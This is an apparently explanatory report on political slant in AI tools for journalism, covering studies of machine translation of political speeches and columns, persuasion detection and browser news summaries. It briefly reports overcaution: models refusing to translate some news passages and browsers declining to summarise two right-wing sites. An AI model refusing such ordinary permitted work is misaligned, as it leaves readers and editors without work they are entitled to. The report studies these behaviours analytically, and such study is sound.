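Suppose that columnists on each side of a debate make 100 checkable claims, of which 10 are false on one side and 30 on the other. A tool finds 80 per cent of the false claims and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of the true ones on both sides. It will object to 8 + 9 = 17 claims from the first side and 24 + 7 = 31 from the second. Columnists on the second side will notice that the tool objects to their claims almost twice as often, although its error rates are the same for both sides.

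The same totals could come from a biased tool. Suppose each side makes 20 false claims. The tool flags 12 of the first side's false claims and 5 of its true ones, for a total of 17. It flags 19 of the second side's false claims and 12 of its true ones, for a total of 31.

So counting objections can't show whether a tool is biased. An editor who forced the totals to be equal in the first case would have to let false claims through on one side or object to more true ones on the other. It is fairer to compare error rates, meaning the share of true claims the tool rejected and the share of false claims it missed on each side. That requires a list of correct answers that both sides accept. Official statistics can provide one for the number of tram passengers, but not for whether the tram pushed up rents.

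The developers' definitions leave room for political slant. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Both also want factual accuracy. But someone still has to decide which questions are open, and the two sides often disagree about that.

Other definitions avoid the problem by leaving out whether a model's answers are true. Nadeem and colleagues measure bias as the distance from the middle of the political compass, √(x² + y²), where x is the economic score and y the social one. By this measure, a model counts as more neutral whenever its answers move towards the middle, even if the evidence supports one side. The middle also depends on which 62 statements the questionnaire contains.

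Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors asked users to judge whether models' answers were slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. Trust matters to a newspaper, but a model tuned to readers' perceptions could learn to leave false figures uncorrected, because readers who believe a false figure will probably see its correction as slanted.

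Training on facts does not remove the problem either. Germani and Spitale cite work in which some reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, favoured left-leaning statements even after training on statements verified as true. One possible explanation is that more of the left's positions happen to fit the facts in the training data. Another is that whoever compiled those facts chose topics that suit the left. A third is that the lean was there before and the new training failed to remove it. The lean would be a side effect of accuracy under the first explanation, but a fault to correct under the other two.

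## Translating political argument: parliamentary speeches, war vocabulary and lost rhetoric

A model can change an opinion column's politics just by translating it, because a single column requires dozens of choices between words that differ in force and political slant.

### The tram column in German

Here are three phrases from the tram column, each with a strong and a weak German version.

| English | Strong version | Weak version |
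| --- | --- | --- |
| "squandered 40 million euros" | "40 Millionen Euro verpulvert" (blew 40 million euros) | "40 Millionen Euro ausgegeben" (spent 40 million euros) |
| "we are supposed to applaud" | "wir sollen auch noch klatschen" (we're meant to clap as well) | "wir sollten applaudieren" (we ought to applaud) |
| "buying toys" | "sich Spielzeug kaufen" (buying itself toys) | "solche Anschaffungen tätigen" (making purchases of this kind) |

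An editor in a hurry might accept "ausgegeben" ("spent") and "solche Anschaffungen" ("such purchases"), since neither is false. But together they make an angry column read like a report on a council's purchases, and a fact-checker wouldn't notice because all the figures are unchanged.

The irony is even easier to lose. *Wir sollen applaudieren* means that somebody expects us to applaud, but adding one letter gives *wir sollten applaudieren*, which can mean that the council deserves applause.

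A translation can also be too strong. *Verprasst*, another dictionary equivalent of "squandered", suggests that the council spent the money on high living, which comes close to accusing councillors of misconduct.

Translation can also blur who is speaking. In German, *Die Straßenbahn ist ein Spielzeug* is the writer's own statement that the tram is a toy, while *Die Straßenbahn sei ein Spielzeug* reports someone else's view. English has no matching verb form, so a translator has to add something like "critics say". Without it, the columnist seems to hold a view they may have quoted only to reject.

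Some names express a political position on their own. "Judea and Samaria" is the Israeli government's name for most of the West Bank. A translator who writes "the West Bank" refers to the same area but drops the author's position on whose it is. Human translators have to make these choices too, so a loaded choice in a machine translation isn't necessarily a flaw specific to machines. *Contested naming practices in the Palestinian–Israeli conflict* compares how governments, other institutions and media outlets translated the names in two political plans.

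The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, has examples of language models making several of these changes. A speech attacking a president comes out as neutral or even as praise, Kremlin statements turn into praise for the Ukrainian government, and a model adds a clarifying sentence without marking it as a translator's note. GDELT's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* describes models refusing to translate some news passages, which is at least easier to spot than a rewritten speech. These examples come without counts, so they don't show how often such changes or refusals happen.

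### Measuring whether the rhetoric survives

One way to measure the loss is to label the frames and persuasion techniques in both the original and the translation, then compare the labels. The English tram column would get the label "loaded language" for "squandered" and "toys", and a frame of waste. The weak German version would get no "loaded language" label and perhaps a frame of public spending.

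Much of the groundwork for this comes from Task 3 of the 2023 SemEval competition, which covered online news in nine languages. Teams had to decide whether an article was opinion, reporting or satire, and identify its frames and persuasion techniques. The training corpus had about 1,700 articles in six languages, with labels covering 23 persuasion techniques.

One strong team's work shows how little a single system could do at the time. *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) reports placing joint first in German on genre, first in three languages on frames, and second in English on persuasion techniques. The team used different models for each task, and for persuasion techniques they trained one model for English and another for the other languages.

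Later competitions covered new languages and kinds of text. CheckThat! 2024 used articles in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene. A 2025 competition on Slavic languages moved from news to parliamentary debates and social media, which are closer to opinion columns, and raised the number of techniques to 25.

Part of that competition's data is now available as a corpus, which Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*. Its 222 documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian contain 7,412 marked passages. About half of the Bulgarian and Polish sentences and 59 per cent of the Russian ones contain at least one technique. Loaded language is the most common, with 1,110 cases.

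The researchers asked five language models from 2024 and 2025 (two small OpenAI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3) whether each sentence used each of six broad strategies. They gave the models no labelled examples. The table shows the best F1 any of the five achieved.

| Strategy | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on reputation | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
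| Manipulative wording, including loaded language | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Simplification, such as naming one cause where there are many | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Justification, such as appeals to fear or values | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Distraction, such as changing the subject | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Call, such as slogans | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

"Squandered" and "toys" belong to a strategy that these models detect moderately well. The hint that the tram pushed up rents would fall under simplification, which they detect less well. Human annotators also found simplification hard to identify, because they had to consider which other causes the author left out.

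Scores this low would make it misleading to compare an original with its translation. Suppose a column has 20 sentences with manipulative wording, and a model finds half of them in either language. It would mark ten in the original and ten in a perfect translation, but if its mistakes in the two languages are unrelated, only about five would be the same sentences. Half of the rhetoric found in the original would seem to have disappeared, although the translator lost nothing. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the false loss would be smaller. A fair test would still need to measure the apparent loss in a good human translation of the same column and count only the loss beyond that.

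Stance is simpler to label, since there are only three options. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, adapt two standard statistical tests to check whether translation shifts it. The first, McNemar's test, ignores the texts whose stance stays the same and compares the changes in each direction. Its usual form is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose someone labels 200 columns and their translations as critical or not critical of the government. If b columns change from critical to not critical and c change the other way, McNemar's statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). When b is 30 and c is 10, the statistic is 400 / 40 = 10, far above 3.84, a threshold it would exceed by chance only about one time in twenty. When b and c are both 20, it is 0. Translation changed the labels of 40 columns in both cases, but only the first case shows a systematic shift toward being less critical.

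The second test, the two-proportion Z-test, compares the share of critical texts before and after translation. With 120 critical originals and 100 critical translations, z is about 2.0, barely over the threshold of 1.96. The same shift is harder to detect with this test because it ignores which translation belongs to which original.

Shafiabadi and Yvon first confirmed that the tests react to translations they had deliberately distorted. They then found that none of twelve multilingual models reliably preserved stance in every language direction. This standard is strict, because one bad direction is enough to fail a model. A perfectly faithful model tested in 20 directions would fail at least one by chance about 64 per cent of the time, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result is a good reason to test a model in the languages a newspaper uses, but it doesn't mean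 that most translations change the author's stance.

### Parliamentary speeches in 21 languages

Translation could also disadvantage some political camps by rendering their words less well. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) tested this on European Parliament speeches, which are short, partisan and available in official translations.

They aligned speeches from 2009 to 2011 sentence by sentence across 21 languages, recorded each speaker's political group, and kept only the 72,234 sentences with a clean match in every language. They tested on the 23,386 sentences from 2011. Five open models translated these from each language into each of the others, making 420 language pairs. The models were Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

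Lerner and Yvon scored the translations with two automatic measures. BLEU rates how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of the official translation, from 0 to 100. COMET is a trained program that estimates quality from the original, the machine translation and the official one. Neither measure's scores are comparable across all language pairs, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair, gave 0 points to the worst and 7 to the best, and averaged the points over all 420 pairs. A model that treated the groups equally would give each an average of about 3.5.

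The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the groups ordered roughly from left to right. The last column is the average of the published BLEU scores for the 21 target languages.

| Group | Points, BLEU | Points, COMET | Average BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Left / Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 24.1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 | 25.5 |
| Greens / European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 | 25.1 |
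| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 | 25.4 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 | 25.4 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 | 25.0 |
| Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 3.33 | 3.44 | 25.1 |
| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 | 24.4 |

The three large centrist groups got the best translations, and the radical left and the members without a group mostly got the worst. Quality did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The groups ranked in almost the same order for the two sizes of Llama (a correlation of 0.98), although the larger one translated better overall. The Greens ranked in the middle by BLEU but near the bottom by COMET.

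The ranks exaggerate the differences between groups, because a group that is always slightly worse gets the same 0 points as one that is always much worse. The gap in average BLEU between the best and worst groups is only 1.4 points. The largest gap in any target language is in German, where members without a group scored 22.3 and the Conservatives 26.0. The speaker's language made far more difference. The same model scored 48.7 when translating from Spanish into English and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

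Even small gaps can have political causes, so Lerner and Yvon looked for other explanations. Speakers from different groups might talk about different subjects, some of which are harder to translate. They used the parliamentary committee as a stand-in for the subject and found that the subject mattered, but the group had a separate effect in 288 of the 420 pairs by BLEU and 411 by COMET. The language the speaker used didn't explain the pattern either.

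The study did not control for style. Politicians far from the centre may use more sarcasm and more unusual expressions, which would make their speeches harder for any system to translate, whatever their politics. Columnists also try to write distinctively, so their work could be harder to translate for the same reason.

A follow-up paper, *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models*, offers an explanation that fits this. It found that translation quality tracks the *perplexity* of the speeches, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

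perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives each successive word. If every word has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. These probabilities are from the model before it is trained to follow instructions, so the differences between parties probably come from the original training text. Speeches from outsider parties may resemble that text less.

These results don't show whether the models made anyone sound more moderate or more extreme, because BLEU penalizes replacing "verpulvert" (squandered) with "ausgegeben" (spent) as much as replacing "Straßenbahn" with "Tram", which means the same thing. The models are also small by current standards. A current model would presumably translate every group better, though the comparison between the two Llamas suggests that the order of the groups could stay the same.

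### A recipe in the enemy's language

Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, tested whether a single charged word in the prompt can bring politics into the translation of a harmless text. They asked models to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, "neighbour", without naming the language.

The requests were in 17 languages, and the recipe was always in English. It was for either plain pancakes or a dish from a country where the request's language is spoken, such as borscht for Ukrainian. The researchers sent 196 different requests to eight models, ten times each, and collected 15,680 responses. Because they used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, these responses contain little more information than the 1,568 from sending each request once to each model.

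The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Mistral Large and four Chinese models (GLM-5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They could reasonably have asked which language the user meant. GPT-5 and Claude did this most often, but many responses picked a language without asking. Every model translated into Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, into Arabic for Hebrew, into Spanish for Portuguese and into Lao for Thai.

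Russian was the most common choice after English for nearly every model and word. Its share was higher for pancakes than for national dishes, which suggests that models fall back on Russian when they have little other information. No model defaulted to its maker's language.

Among the American models, Claude connected only 11 pairs of request language and target language, GPT-5 connected 25, and Gemini connected 39. The Chinese models connected between 35 and 42. Mistral Large almost stopped translating when the word was "coloniser", and when the word was "aggressor" it sometimes replied in Russian to requests written in Spanish or Portuguese.

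Gorovaia and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They report no single rate for the effect and ran no significance tests. GPT-4o sorted the responses into categories, and its errors could have shaped the patterns.

The study also can't show that the models slanted a translation, because fulfilling the request requires guessing who the enemy is. A model that chooses Russian for a Ukrainian user has made a sensible guess about what the user means, and the researchers warn against reading that choice as a political position. They didn't compare the wording of the translated recipes either.

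But the same guess could cause problems in a column. A Ukrainian columnist might write that schools should stop teaching "the aggressor's language". Translating this phrase as "Russian" would identify the language correctly but remove the accusation. A model might also name the wrong country where the columnist was deliberately vague.

### Hebrew, Russian and Ukrainian

Two smaller studies used real political texts. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, compared how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English, focusing on terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 shifted texts politically to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini stayed closer to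 the originals.

ChatGPT-4 seems to adopt whatever wording is common in the target language, since a fixed political preference would make it lean the same way in both directions. "Militant" and "West Bank" are ordinary words in much of the English-language press, and the opposing terms are ordinary in much of the Hebrew press. If so, telling the model to be neutral won't help much, because the usual wording may well pass for neutral in each language. Telling it to keep the author's terms, with a list of the contested ones, would address the problem more directly.

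The other study, *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026), concerns a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English version in two conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian, and each time asked it to translate the statement, analyse its political meaning and describe the signatories.

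The facts were the same in both analyses, including the date, the kinds of organisations and Zelensky's 73 per cent of the vote. But in the Russian analysis, the signatories were a "quasi-elite" exercising "ideological supervision", and the statement was a "manifesto of limited sovereignty". In the Ukrainian one, they were a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite", and the statement was a declaration of "conditions of loyalty". Smirnov thinks the most likely cause is the training data, since state media and their allies produce much of the Russian text on Ukrainian civil society.

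Gorovaia and colleagues cite this as evidence that translations can delegitimise their subject, but the differences Smirnov reports are in the analyses. The study also used only one conversation per language, and a model can give noticeably different answers when asked the same question twice. Ten conversations per language would have shown whether the contrast between the two languages exceeds the variation within each. The study is a striking example of how an explanatory note under a translated column could go wrong, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

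### Mistakes without politics

Some changes that look political are mistakes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) collects errors from translated test questions. In a Slovenian version, "without resolve" became "with decision". In a French one, a 14-year-old boy became a female patient, and in a Romanian one, pounds became kilograms while the prices stayed the same. Nobody would suspect a motive in a test question, but if the Slovenian mistake appeared in a column about a prime minister, readers could easily take it for bias.

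Newer models make similar mistakes, at least in difficult texts. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined English translations of Buddhist scriptures in Pali by models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Among 169 major errors in the passages where the translations differed most, 52 were omissions, 22 confused who did what, 20 were additions and 18 reversed a negation or polarity. Grok made 48 of the omissions, while GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind. Pali is much harder to translate than modern German, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the errors are in news. The same types of error are still worth checking for in opinion writing, where an omission can delete a columnist's qualification and a mistake about who is speaking can turn a quotation into the columnist's own opinion.

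An editor can't tell from one sentence whether a distortion comes from a random slip or a consistent slant, only from many texts. Slips should make about as many columns friendlier to the government as more hostile, while a slant shifts more of them one way, which McNemar's test can detect. Even without a slant, a model that makes more slips with the radical left's speeches than with the centre's will give readers a less accurate picture of the radical left.

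*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) tested three translation models on five languages and found that translation changed the positive or negative tone of texts, but not consistently enough to call it a bias. Those were dedicated translation systems, and chatbots may behave differently. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) found that labels are less likely to survive translation between dissimilar cultures, and that a language model's cultural knowledge can make the drift worse. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), however, found that current models mostly default to representing the source faithfully.

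These findings are compatible because a model can translate most sentences faithfully and still get "Judea and Samaria" wrong. An opinion column is likely to contain more sentences that are hard to translate than a news report.

### Translating into English before checking

Systems often translate a text into English first because models tend to work best in English. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty call this pre-translation and describe it as widespread. They add that a selective version, which translates only parts of a request, is used sporadically and has not been studied systematically.

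The evidence for translation is mixed. It helped with Shah's Greek and Romanian claims but barely helped with the Arabic sentences in the CheckThat! subjectivity task. Ahmad and colleagues also found only a small average advantage for English, so translating often gains little.

How much a translation can lose depends on the source language. In the test by Lerner and Yvon, translations into English were much further from the official version when the source was Lithuanian, Estonian or Hungarian than when it was Spanish or Romanian. Editors are most tempted to translate a text before checking it when the model is weak in the original language, but translations from those languages are often the weakest too.

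Translation errors also add up over a column. Suppose that translation changes the meaning of 2 per cent of checkable claims. For a column with 20 claims, the chance that it changes at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Numbers can be mistranslated too. A German *Billion* is an English trillion, so a system that copies the word will check a figure a thousand times too small and mark a correct statement as badly wrong.

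Pre-translation can also distort research on political slant. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) translated models' answers into English so that another model could judge their stance. The paper lists this as a limitation but calls translation errors unlikely. That seems optimistic, since none of the twelve models tested by Shafiabadi and Yvon preserved stance in every direction.

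For a column, it makes more sense to extract the claims in the original language and translate only those. "The council spent 40 million euros on the tram" has no irony or loaded words that translation could lose, and an editor can quickly compare it with the original. The system should then search in both languages, since the city's rent statistics may exist only in German. It should look for opinion, frames and sarcasm in the original text, even if the model is somewhat weaker in that language, because an English translation may already have replaced "verpulvert" ("squandered") with "spent".

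## Summaries that add or remove the author's slant

A summary leaves out most of a column, so the model that writes it determines how much of the author's anger and argument readers see. Three studies of news summaries seem to conflict on how models change slant. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found in *Frame In, Frame Out* that large models often put more interpretation into a summary than human writers do. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* that models changed the tone of the original in about one summary in five. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* that browser summaries are usually calmer and less partisan than the articles.

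### One sentence per BBC article

Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 27 models' summaries of BBC News articles, 15,499 in all. Each article also came with a one-sentence summary by a human writer. A summary counted as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using evaluative words or stressing one aspect. In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products that contain animals, which adds drama and leaves out the point of the finding, that the meat came from unexpected animals.

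Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of the summaries and agreed with the vote at a kappa of 0.61. When the vote was "framed", the expert agreed 77.8 per cent of the time. When it was "not framed", the expert still found a frame in 16.3 per cent of cases. The researchers used these figures to correct the rates:

rate = 0.778 × F + 0.163 × (1 − F)

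F is the share of summaries that the three models labeled as framed. If they label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is about 0.53.

Human summaries of political news framed the story at about the same rate, and nearly all the large models, such as GPT-4, did so more often. Human writers framed only 31 per cent of health and science stories, and many large models exceeded that too. Smaller models framed less, partly because their summaries were often too poor to convey any interpretation.

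Pastorino and Moosavi estimated the correction from machine-written summaries but applied it to the human-written ones as well. If the three models misjudge human and machine writing at different rates, the gap between the two could be wider or narrower than it appears.

The human writers also worked for the BBC, which has strict rules on impartiality, so a comparison with tabloid writers might have come out differently. Models trained on these BBC summaries framed between 8 and 19 percentage points less than the same models without that training, so models can learn a house style.

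A high rate of framed summaries is not necessarily a fault when the sources are columns, because the label describes only the summary, not how it compares with the column. "The author says the council squandered 40 million euros on a tram" would presumably count as framed, but a good summary of a column that makes this claim should keep its slant.

### The tone of an interview

Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a summary as changing the framing if its label differed from the original's. This method detects only changes of tone, so a summary that turned the tram column into an equally angry attack on landlords would count as unchanged.

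On the reviews, three of the models changed the tone in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 did so in 34.5 per cent. The models differed less on the interviews, which are closer to journalism. The table shows the changes as percentages of all interviews.

| Change of tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative to neutral | 11.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
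| Neutral to negative | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Any change | 24.8 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |

The models made negative interviews sound neutral somewhat more often than they made neutral ones sound negative, and they almost never reversed the tone completely.

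Some of these changes are probably labelling errors, which can also create apparent losses in translations. GPT-4o mini matched the customers' star ratings on 92 per cent of a sample of reviews. If its mistakes on originals and summaries were independent, its two labels would differ up to about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15) even if every summary kept the tone perfectly. The researchers measured about that rate on reviews for every model except Phi-3.

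A change of sentiment label between a text and its summary can also be an improvement. In one of the paper's examples, a customer begins by praising a Samsung tablet and ends by returning it in disappointment. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the negative label matches the customer's verdict. Many opinion columns also begin with concessions and end with the judgement.

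The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports a higher average of 26.4 per cent across all models tested, and adds a test with readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84 per cent of participants would buy a product after reading a machine summary of a review, against 52 per cent after reading the review itself. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a much larger difference. Only 70 people took part, and a choice of tablet is easier to influence than a political opinion.

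### Summaries in Chrome, Edge and Comet

The audit by Xia and colleagues is much larger and tested products that people use. It sampled political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Comet (made by the AI search company Perplexity), and asked each browser's built-in assistant for a summary. All three assistants produced a valid summary for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

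GPT-5.5 checked every sentence of the summaries against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent, and the other 14.7 per cent could not be verified from it. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3 per cent), followed by Comet (83.4) and Chrome (76.6).

The researchers also read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that were inaccurate in some way. Only nine contained an invented claim, each in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. Attribution errors were the most common problem, with 51 cases. In one, the summary credited "rights advocates and local officials" with a single activist's prediction that around 200 immigration agents would start raids before dawn in Chicago. Another 37 sentences stated outright something the article only implied. A summary that said the tram had pushed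 up rents would make this error.

In one "contradiction," the summary corrected the article, which had given a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's book. Readers of the summary get the right title but don't learn that the article was wrong, which a fact-check should reveal.

GPT-5.2 rated the political slant and anger of articles and their summaries. Of the left-wing or right-wing articles, 30.8 per cent received a less slanted summary, while only 2.6 per cent of neutral articles received a slanted one. The summaries toned down 56.1 per cent of the angry articles and added anger to 2.3 per cent of the others. Edge toned down the largest share of angry articles (73 per cent) and Comet the smallest (42 per cent). GPT-5.2 rated 791 articles but only 37 of Edge's summaries as strongly angry.

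The pattern was different for fear, which summaries reduced in 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and introduced in 11.7 per cent of the others. They often introduced it by dropping the author's caveats. An MSNBC article used calculations and quotes from both sides to explain, over 20 paragraphs, why promised government cheques were unlikely to arrive. The summaries opened by saying the payments would almost certainly not happen. In the same way, a summary could make a columnist who reaches a conclusion reluctantly sound blunt.

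### Why the results fit together

Suppose a model summarises the tram column as "A columnist accuses the council of wasting money on a tram while nurses struggle to find homes", and a human editor writes "A columnist questions the cost of the new tram". By the standards of Pastorino and Moosavi, the model has framed the story more than the editor did. By those of Xia and colleagues, it has softened the column by dropping the toys and the sarcasm. Both judgements are right, because the first compares the model's summary with the editor's and the second compares it with the original column.

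The studies also measure different things. A summary can keep the author's interpretation but lose their anger, or become more negative without shifting politically left or right.

The age of the models matters less than it seems to. Alessa and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and the browsers in the audit ran on models from 2026. But the audit's results for negative tone imply that the label changed for about 22 per cent of all pairs of article and summary, close to the 22 to 26 per cent for the interviews. The changes did differ in direction. In the audit, nearly four-fifths of them made a negative text neutral, compared with 53 to 64 per cent of the changes between negative and neutral in the interviews. Newer models may be more cautious, but the audit could also have started with more negative texts, and this comparison can't show which explains the difference.

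Summarising several articles together may work differently from summarising one. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of articles on the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The combined summaries included too little centrist material and too much partisan material. A tool that combines several columns on one topic has to do this harder task, because it must choose between authors as well as between sentences.

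### Praise for Republicans and criticism of Democrats

The browsers toned down 41.2 per cent of the articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6 per cent of those critical of Republicans. The gap was widest in Edge (53 against 24 per cent), followed by Chrome (40 against 24) and Comet (31 against 20). The browsers toned down articles favourable to Democrats and articles critical of them at about the same rate (34.9 and 33.3 per cent).

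Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. Their explanation is that praise is easier to remove than criticism. An article can praise a politician through emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is often the substance of the article. They also found that anti-Republican articles tend to focus only on criticising Republicans. Criticism of Democrats often appears as a side issue in articles that mainly support Republicans, so a summary can leave it out. In the full dataset, 27 per cent of the articles critical of Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14 per cent of those critical of Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

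This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five articles of each kind, and the researchers claim only that it explains part of the pattern. It can't explain why Edge differs from the other two browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really be biased towards softening pro-Republican content.

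Labelling errors could also produce part of the gap. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrongly labels 2 per cent of 9,000 neutral articles as favourable to Republicans and another 2 per cent as critical of them, or 180 of each. These errors would be about 22 per cent of the 835 articles labelled "favourable", but only 4 per cent of the 4,203 labelled "critical". Even if the summaries kept every article's slant, most of the mislabelled articles would have summaries labelled neutral, so the browsers would seem to soften praise at a much higher rate than criticism.

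Comparing totals can avoid this problem, since errors in both directions roughly cancel out. The table, calculated from the audit's published counts, shows how much rarer each slant was among the summaries than among the articles.

| Slant | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing | 2,919 | −25% | −21% | −9% |
| Right-wing | 2,477 | −48% | −14% | 0% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | −16% | −17% | −5% |
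| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | −33% | −25% | −22% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | −20% | −19% | −15% |

Chrome and Comet now reduce praise and criticism of Republicans by similar amounts, while Edge still removes far more of the praise. However, all three browsers reduce criticism of Democrats more than criticism of Republicans, and praise of Republicans more than praise of Democrats. Both differences help the Democrats. On the general measure of slant, Chrome and Comet instead lose more left-wing slant than right-wing slant. Edge's asymmetry is therefore well supported, but whether Chrome and Comet favour a side depends on the measure.

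The effect also depends on the subject. On immigration, the browsers softened right-wing articles more often than left-wing ones (36 against 16 per cent), while on guns they softened left-wing articles more often (36 against 28 per cent). *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) had earlier found a more uniform pattern. Several models' summaries of 20,344 articles on five contested issues had a pro-Democratic lean, which was strongest on guns.

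The audit also lacks results for two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge. The researchers had planned to include them, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. For readers of those sites, this refusal matters more than softened wording in a summary would.

### Opinion pieces in the audit

The audit's sample could include opinion pieces, because the researchers kept every article with a political headline except those under 100 words and pages that were purely video or audio. They rated how personal each text was, and 996 articles, about 7 per cent, received the top rating, which meant mainly subjective opinions or personal anecdotes. Many of these are probably columns, although some will be first-person reports. Only 361 of Edge's summaries, 318 of Chrome's and 270 of Comet's received the same rating.

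Xia and colleagues do not report separate results for these articles, so the 30.8 per cent and 56.1 per cent are not rates for columns. Summaries of articles from magazines that publish a lot of commentary were at least as accurate as the rest. Reason, a libertarian magazine, had the highest average of the 15 outlets, with 87 per cent of sentences supported.

The audit's measures also work badly for columns. GPT-5.2 rated slant under instructions to ignore viewpoints that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". If a columnist calls inheritance tax theft and demands its abolition, the summary "The author calls inheritance tax theft and wants to abolish it" keeps that view and attributes it. Under these rules, though, the summary is neutral and counts as a reduction in slant. Some of the softening of opinion pieces therefore comes from attributing views correctly.

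The accuracy check has the opposite weakness, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to disregard references to the author before comparing a sentence with the article. A summary stating as fact that the council had wasted its money would probably count as supported, since the article contains the same assertion. The score could therefore miss opinion presented as fact, which is the mistake an opinion editor would worry about most.

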